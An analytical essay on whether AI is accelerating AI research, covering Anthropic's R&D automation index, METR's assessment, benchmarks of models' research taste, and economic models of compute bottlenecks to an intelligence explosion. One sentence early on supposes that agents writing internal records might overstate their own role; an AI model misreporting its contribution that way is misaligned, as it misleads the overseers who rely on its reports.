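Anthropic has measured how much of its research AI does and how much direction people give it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5 to Slack messages and other internal records. In August 2026, 26% of the company's AI research and development was at level 4, where Claude "leads" and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5, full autonomy.

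Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Bias in the ratings might explain some of the rise from under 1% to 26%, but only if the bias grew. It could have grown if, for example, agents now write more of the records and overstate their own part.

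A job at level 4 can take ten minutes or ten days, so the index can rise without any change in how long agents stay coherent. It may also rise without agents replacing any human work. Suppose a team does 100 jobs a month under human direction, and agents add 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before, such as extra plots or routine checks. If the index counted each job equally, Claude would lead 35 of 135 jobs, or 26%, and the team would still direct the same 100.

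The index is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and did it instantly, research would be 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise level 4 work, or larger, because Claude also speeds up much of the rest. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. That is a long extrapolation from an index that Anthropic calls a prototype.

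### Why heavy use does not show faster science

OpenAI's measures of use have grown much faster than its success rates. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" (eight hours of agent running time each) for every human workday, and by October the figure per researcher had reached 5.7 a day. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports the largest increase, a 124-fold rise in a typical research employee's output since December.

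These numbers measure the inputs to research. eWeek explains that an agent-workday counts the combined running time of agents working in parallel, including agents that other agents start. Three agents that spend a day on the same repair add three days to the total, even if two of them fail. A careless agent also adds more to the total than a careful one. OpenAI's median researcher now uses $3,000 of agent work in 1.25 days, as much as GPT-5.6 Sol spent on its weak paper in the shadow evaluation.

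The number of experiments per person is a more direct measure of research, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents. The count also doesn't measure the experiments' value. If the optimiser team replaced one run on its largest model with fifty short runs on its smallest, its count would rise fiftyfold, but the question that mattered would go unanswered.

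A more modest measure, how often researchers ask people for technical help, may be better evidence that agents remove real delays. OpenAI's researchers ask for less help in one of the main internal support channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that has taken over the questions. This shows that agents are resolving a common cause of waiting, but not how much sooner a better model arrives as a result.

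Anthropic's equivalent figure is the amount of code that its contributors merge into the company's software. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, cautions that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive, but he assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents need two lines where a person needed one, the eightfold rise is equivalent to only a fourfold rise, without accounting for whether the code was useful. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

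Employees' own estimates are even higher. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who finishes her own part faster may then have to wait for a colleague's review or for chips to become available.

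### Has progress itself sped up?

A more direct approach is to measure whether models are improving faster. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's own index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, which may partly reflect the different periods and versions of the index.

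The loss of OpenAI's models has also fallen much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The recent surge in agent use may take months to affect finished models, so these figures don't show that the surge was wasted.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for such a speed-up, with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. In August, the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

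Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier model card gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

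METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez writes in her account of the report that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other causes would account for the rest of the increase to 1.9 times. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly require AI alone to double the pace, and Cotra thinks the company had already crossed its threshold.

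There are good reasons to doubt both the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

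Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

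The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed in current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

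Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without agents that could do a researcher's job alone for days. In that case, long-horizon autonomy can hardly be necessary for much faster AI research, though it may still be necessary for research without people.

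## Research taste as the constraint

If Anthropic sped up mainly by having AI assist people, those people probably still contribute something agents lack. Some critics of the long-horizon argument think this is research taste.

### Strategic and tactical taste

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, divides it into two kinds. Strategic taste is skill at choosing a problem. Tactical taste is skill at designing experiments that distinguish between competing explanations and at interpreting ambiguous results. The optimiser team used strategic taste when it gave its chips to the optimiser instead of a rival idea about training data. It would use tactical taste to ask for a larger test after seeing savings of 8%, 5% and 1%.

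General intelligence doesn't guarantee research taste. A gifted mathematician who had never trained a model could follow every argument about a new optimiser rule, but she would not know which kinds of change usually stop working on large models. People mostly learn that by watching such changes fail.

Taste also differs from novel insight, since it involves choosing among ideas rather than producing them. A researcher may invent a new rule without realising that it is the best of her twenty ideas, while a colleague who never has an original idea may reliably back the right one of other people's.

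### How taste multiplies compute

Suppose 5% of a junior researcher's experiments produce a useful finding, compared with 15% of a senior researcher's. To get 12 findings, the junior researcher needs 240 runs and the senior researcher needs 80. If each run takes 100 GPU-hours, the junior researcher uses 24,000 GPU-hours and the senior researcher 8,000. Raising the junior researcher's success rate to 15% would therefore increase her output as much as giving her three times as many chips.

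More generally,

findings = (C / k) × q

where C is the available compute, k is the compute used per run, and q is the share of runs that pay off. Doubling q has the same effect as doubling C. Good taste can also reduce k, for example by stopping a hopeless run early or by finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Because of this effect, some forecasts of AI progress treat taste as a multiplier on compute.

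Taste matters most when a company can afford only a few runs. With 100 small runs, the junior and senior researchers are both almost certain to find something. With three very large runs, the junior researcher has a 14% chance of finding anything and the senior researcher has a 39% chance.

By the same formula, someone whose experiments always produced a finding would get 6.7 times as many findings as the senior researcher from the same chips. Better taste could raise output beyond that only through more valuable findings or experiments that need less compute.

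### Testing whether models can choose a problem

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models could predict which research would be influential. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Models compared the papers in pairs, using short descriptions of their core ideas. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking and measured its correlation with the citation ranking.

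Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Rewording the question didn't help, and longer summaries of the methods helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often contain hints about the results. Mahajan and colleagues used this figure as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste, so they were confident that the models' taste was not superhuman. No people had taken the test, so they did not conclude that the models were worse than people. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a good choice, since they partly reflect fashion and the authors' fame.

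*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a later project of Anthropic's fellows programme, tests how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both are among the strongest models at agentic tasks.

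This is some evidence that strategic taste does not automatically improve with the ability to complete long tasks. But each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models. The test also measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. The experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before their discussions, and 68% after the discussions and a filter for confidence. Strategic taste may therefore be harder to define than the phrase "human level" suggests.

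In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They gave agents the literature on four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals matched the papers people published in those fields between January and August 2026, using how closely those papers matched one another as the human baseline. On average, the agents reached only 18% of the baseline for ideas and about 26% for the literature cited.

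The agents matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their concrete approaches and research plans. In blind ratings by human experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper fared worst, which makes it less likely that the models found good directions that people had overlooked.

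Agreement with a community is an imperfect measure of taste, because a community can follow fashions. The human researchers could also learn from work published during 2026, while the agents saw nothing after 2025. Newer models also did not always score higher. In the field of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released by Meta in April 2025, scored about 6% on matching ideas in one set-up, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 2.3%. The human papers scored 13.6% against one another. Either newer models have not gained this kind of taste, or high scores reflect something else, such as conventional proposals.

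### Testing whether models can choose the next experiment

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested tactical taste on eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, coded and ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

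Jaffe and Sherburn defined a model's "compute multiplier" as the computation the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4's was 0.03. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

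The models' final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become much faster at reaching a given result, but their best results have improved more slowly. This matters for AI research because a company may value a better optimiser more than getting the same optimiser sooner.

Models were also weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In the optimiser project, an agent with this habit could mistake noise for a real 1% saving.

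TasteVal's tasks also have a clear, quickly computed score, which gives the models more guidance than researchers usually get. To test how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice data on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The comparison also favoured the experts, who had done the tasks with the score visible.

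Even this harder version leaves out much of what research requires, because someone had already decided that the task was worth doing and which score measured success. The optimiser team would have to decide for itself whether to optimise loss, training time or memory use, whether a small model was a good enough stand-in for the company's largest one, and when the project was no longer worth the chips it used. An agent could excel at every task in TasteVal and still make these decisions badly.

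The gap between TasteVal and *IdeaTaste* probably has a similar cause. In TasteVal, a model can try an approach, see its score and change course many times, so a poor first plan does little harm. In *IdeaTaste*, it has to describe a promising approach before seeing any results. Models seem better at improving an approach through feedback than at judging it in advance.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested more directly whether models can judge experiments in advance. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments for each paper and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results, rating 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. The proposing agent's top-ranked experiment was the most valued of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had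 written down first worked about as well.

The agents may have ranked their ideas mostly by how readily they came to mind. In nearly half of cases, the agent's favourite was the experiment it had written first, and these early ideas were also the most obvious. Kanke had no human rankings for comparison, and all the judgements of value came from models, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better. It does suggest that generating worthwhile experiments and choosing which to run first are separate skills.

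### What researchers at AI companies still decide

In the company's November 2026 report, OpenAI's researchers said they were still better than its models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some said agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely before scaling it up.

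For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people.

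These are recollections, and people may overestimate their own part in an idea. The change between the two models is small, but it took only about two months. One pre-training researcher still claimed to be better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers include researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, provides a more detailed record. It analyses 769 task records from the model's development, contributed by 56 participants. AI proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods and settings but only 16.9% of decisions about goals. People made the final choice in 85.5% of the decisions about methods and 93.4% of those about goals.

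People may have kept the final say simply because they were in charge, so these figures don't prove that they chose better. Records of what happened when work went wrong are more useful. Human help moved work forward in 76% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty. People supplied missing context or clarified what they wanted in 35.2% of the tasks, diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%, and took over the work in only 0.7%.

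An agent that needs missing context may have forgotten it or never had access to it, whereas an agent that needs a new diagnosis or method more likely lacks judgement. The near-equal shares therefore suggest that poor judgement was a common obstacle but not the only one. They don't show how much improving the agents' coherence would have helped, because participants didn't record whether the agents had once known the missing context.

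### Does taste come from seeing projects through?

The main dispute is whether agents will learn research taste by finishing long projects, in which case longer horizons have to come first, or whether taste is a separate ability. If it is separate, a company could double its agents' time horizon without improving their choice of experiments.

Several results favour the first view. Two of the strongest agentic models chose between safety proposals no better than chance, and the agents in the six-day shadow evaluation committed to weak experiments within hours, before they had much to forget. Kanke also compared each agent's forecasts with those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written plans. The agent had also searched the literature and designed the experiments, but its forecasts were not measurably more accurate, so the extra work had not noticeably improved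 its judgement.

However, those agents made their forecasts before any experiment was run. On the second view, researchers learn taste by finding out they were wrong. A researcher who designs the optimiser test but leaves before the largest run never learns that the saving shrank. Agents that can't finish long projects would miss the same kind of feedback.

Other TasteVal results fit this view. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their score after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. The models that kept making progress late in a run also tended to have higher compute multipliers, but this doesn't show which ability came first, because better general reasoning could explain both.

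The second view also depends on agents keeping the lessons from one project to the next. *Atria Dawn*'s developers found that what an agent learned from a failed run stayed in that session or its notes, and later tasks needed similar diagnoses again, while the researchers carried the lessons into their next project. A person may need ten years of projects to develop good taste. An agent that can work coherently for a month but starts from scratch each time would complete many projects without gaining the same experience.

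Developers could close this gap as Aschenbrenner suggested, by training models on the records of past projects. That might also remove the need for long horizons, because a model can learn from a project's outcome without having worked on it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained fairly small language models to predict which of two competing ideas would perform better, using a dataset of 11,488 pairs they built from 724 public benchmark rankings.

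Models have also improved at predicting outcomes without such special training. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The simplest method assumes that the last score will repeat. The models have closed about half of the gap between that method's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

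Predicting scores helps with tactical taste because an agent can skip experiments whose results it can already predict. It helps less with strategic taste, since an agent could correctly predict that an experiment will succeed without knowing whether its success would matter. For example, the optimiser team already knows that longer training will lower the loss, but that doesn't make training for longer a good research project.

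### Experience, compute and cheap trials

If researchers learn taste from experiments, taste depends on compute. It can also go out of date, because a lesson about this year's models may not apply to next year's. A simple model combines these two effects. Let T be the number of useful findings per experiment and E the number of experiments a team runs each month. Suppose that each experiment raises T by a small amount a, and that a share d of T becomes obsolete each month. T then settles at the level where gains equal losses:

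aE = dT, so T = aE/d

The team's monthly findings are T × E, or aE²/d. Doubling the number of experiments eventually quadruples the findings, because the team both runs more experiments and chooses them better. This surely overestimates the gain, since researchers usually learn less from later experiments than from early ones, and only so many experiments can produce findings. But the model shows why a shortage of chips could also hold back taste. It also shows that a researcher can get around the shortage by learning more from each experiment, since learning twice as much doubles the findings without more chips.

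AI systems might have an advantage here, since a person can follow only a few of a field's experiments closely, while a model could learn from all of them. But developers would have to turn the results into lasting improvements in the model, a step that *Atria Dawn*'s agents lacked.

Another reply is that cheap trials can replace taste. Kanke's single agents cost an average of about $15 per paper, including running all five experiments. At that price, a company can run everything, so an agent's poor ranking hardly matters.

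But quick tests can mislead. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 5% are good, and the test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Then 40 good ideas and about 48 bad ones pass, so more than half of the apparent findings are false. Repeating the test on these 88 ideas leaves 32 good ones and about two bad ones. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated its experiments, and an agent that doesn't repeat them would miss this correction.

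The whole process takes 1,088 tests. If each test takes five minutes on one chip, a single chip can finish them all in under four days, and the company hardly needs taste. If each takes 100 GPU-hours, the total is almost 109,000 GPU-hours, and choosing better ideas at the start would save a lot of compute.

Trials can also only help to choose among the ideas that agents propose. Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals by up to 17 times, but the agents' match with human research levelled off well below the human level. Running many trials is therefore most likely to replace tactical taste on problems with fast, reliable tests. It can't help much with the optimiser team's final decision about whether to risk a full-scale training run.

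## Experiment compute as the constraint

The optimiser team's final decision is hard because a full-scale training run uses chips that could have run many smaller experiments. Some economists and AI researchers expect a shortage of experiment compute to limit automated research even if agents become excellent researchers. Experiment compute is the computing power used to run experiments, as distinct from that used to run the agents.

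### Why agents need more than their own chips

In its research, an AI company uses chips to run agents, to train and test trial models, and to train the model it will release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate inputs to AI progress. An agent might need only a few minutes of chip time to write a new optimiser rule, but the team has to train models with the rule to find out whether it works, because nobody can reliably predict from the code alone how a large network will learn.

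Most research and development compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Moving all of OpenAI's final-run compute to experiments would have increased its experiment compute by only a ninth.

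Experimenting on small models saves chips, but results can change with scale. The optimiser's saving shrank from 8% to 1% as the models grew, while other improvements help more at larger scale. According to research by Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed for pre-training by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3.4 for small models and almost 16 for the largest. A company that tested ideas only on small models could waste a large run on a method that stops working at scale, or discard one that would have worked best on its main product.

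Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the problem as a formula:

near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

The fraction is how many runs the size of its biggest one the company's research chips could support, and x accounts for what the company can learn from smaller runs. If the chips could support two full-size runs and only full-size runs gave reliable results, x would be 1 and the company could do two useful experiments. If runs a thousandth of the size were just as informative, x would be 1,000 and the company could do 2,000. Better researchers might raise x by learning how results change with scale, which is one way labour can replace compute.

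Without such learning, large experiments become scarcer. Training compute for leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. If both rates hold, the number of full-size runs that the world's chips could support falls by roughly a quarter each year.

### A formula for labour and compute

Both sides of the debate use a formula that economists normally apply to workers and machinery:

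output = (a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute, L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, and output is the pace at which algorithms improve. All three equal 1 at the start, so L = 10 means ten times the present labour. The weight of compute, a, is between 0 and 1, and at the start 1% more compute raises output by a%. ρ (rho) describes how well labour and compute replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, adding more of one eventually does almost nothing without more of the other.

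Economists often state the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At σ = 0.7, if wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, a company cuts its labour relative to compute by only about 7%. Economists call the two inputs complements when σ is below 1, which corresponds to a negative ρ, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

Suppose a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives an output of 2.8. A hundred times the labour gives about 6. As labour keeps growing, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, but the average can't fall below 0.5, so output can't exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32.

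At ρ = 0, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1 − a), and output has no ceiling as labour grows. With a = 0.5 and compute fixed, output is proportional to the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, and a million times the labour gives a thousand times the output. The table shows output at a = 0.5 for several values of ρ, with compute unchanged.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
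|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The column for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law for a project in which half of the work waits for chips. ρ is hard to measure because doubling the labour, as in the first row, gives almost the same result in the last three columns. Nobody could tell them apart by watching a company double its staff, although one has a ceiling of 5.7, another has a ceiling of 32 and the third has none.

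The ceiling also depends on a, the weight on compute, which may be higher than 0.5 at AI companies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that these companies are held back by computing power for experiments, not the number of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. At ρ = 0, that guess implies a weight of 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. With a = 0.7 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 6. This is one person's guess, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which also suggests a weight above one half.

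### Epoch AI's case and Forethought's reply

The dispute is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without any extra chips. Epoch AI argued that if labour and compute are complements, the acceleration can last only until compute runs short. It acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch AI concluded that even this elasticity would stop an explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

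Tom Davidson quotes and answers this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He reconstructs Epoch AI's claim as a ceiling of about six times today's pace, because an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. Progress would slow as it approached the ceiling, because later improvements are harder to find and take more experiments. He accepts that this would rule out an intelligence explosion if the formula and the elasticity were right for AI research.

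He doubts the number because it comes from factories. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. The first row of the table supports him, since it is hard to tell a low ceiling from no ceiling with data from that range. But the same uncertainty means ρ could also be lower than the factory estimates.

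Factory data also don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its typical one. Better taste makes each unit of compute more productive, so such gains are plausible even with a fixed number of chips, though eight guesses are weak evidence of their size.

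He also argues that companies could reorganise. Over decades, whole economies behave as if ρ were close to 0, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might find such methods in days or weeks. The comparison is imperfect, because firms that reorganise over decades can also buy different machines, while the AI company in this argument must use the chips it already has.

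Davidson's best argument is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A company that learns to train the same model with half the compute can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year for part of that period, so extra people may have made up for the missing large runs. That would be a case of labour replacing compute, though with a much smaller increase in labour than an intelligence explosion would involve.

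He also finds the ceilings implausibly low. He thinks unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, by shrinking experiments, stopping bad ones early and making every part of the software more efficient. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate relies on his own judgement and conversations with researchers, so it will not persuade someone who thinks research speed has a low ceiling, a position he says deserves more study.

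Finally, he objects to treating compute as a weakest link, because AI systems could improve by several routes and only one of them needs to work with few chips. One such route is a better harness, the software around the model. But harnesses have so far made agents more consistent without raising their best results much, so the gains from this route may be small.

Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone could in less than a year do as much for training as having 100,000 times as many chips. He thinks the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little until labour has grown far more than a thousandfold, but in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour already makes research 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0.

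### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory estimate with one from AI companies. They reasoned that if wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will use more compute per employee, and will do so more strongly if compute is a good replacement for labour. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula implies

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is therefore the elasticity. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, or 27 observations in all.

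Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour adds nothing without more experiments. If both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5) and the other input stays fixed, a hundred times the labour would multiply output by about 35 at an elasticity of 2.58 and would not raise it at all at zero.

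A simplified example shows why the two results differ so much. Suppose that over some years wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest models need 100 times as much of it. A company responds by giving each researcher 100 times the compute. Measured in raw compute, the elasticity is 2, so compute appears to be an excellent substitute for labour. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and each researcher still runs the same number. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the company did not cut back when the price rose. Which figure is right depends on whether research needs raw compute or full-size runs.

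The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024 implies a research-to-training ratio of nine to one, although the two figures may define research differently. The gap wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

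The first elasticity estimate also changes with smaller choices. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. An elasticity of 0.89 would make labour and compute complements, with a ceiling of roughly 300 at a = 0.5, although Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks.

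Whitfill and Wu show that these differences matter for an intelligence explosion. With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed supply of chips, algorithms could improve explosively only if each improvement made later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

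Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out more by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets. Because that is expensive, companies could vary the number of AI agents instead of people, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The manager survey could help to establish compute's weight a, but it is unlikely to establish ρ, because a manager would have to distinguish a gain of 40% from one of 41%. Varying the number of agents allows a better test, since a company can give one team a hundred times as many agents as another far more easily than a hundred times as many people.

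### Experiments that have to wait for each other

The formula also assumes that any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, argues that this assumption will fail when the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

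Time can also limit AI research, even when a company has plenty of compute. Suppose the optimiser team needs four large tests, and the result of each determines the design of the next. If each test takes three weeks, the project takes at least twelve. Extra chips would let the team pursue other projects at the same time, but in Trammell's account only technical advances such as faster chips could shorten the sequence.

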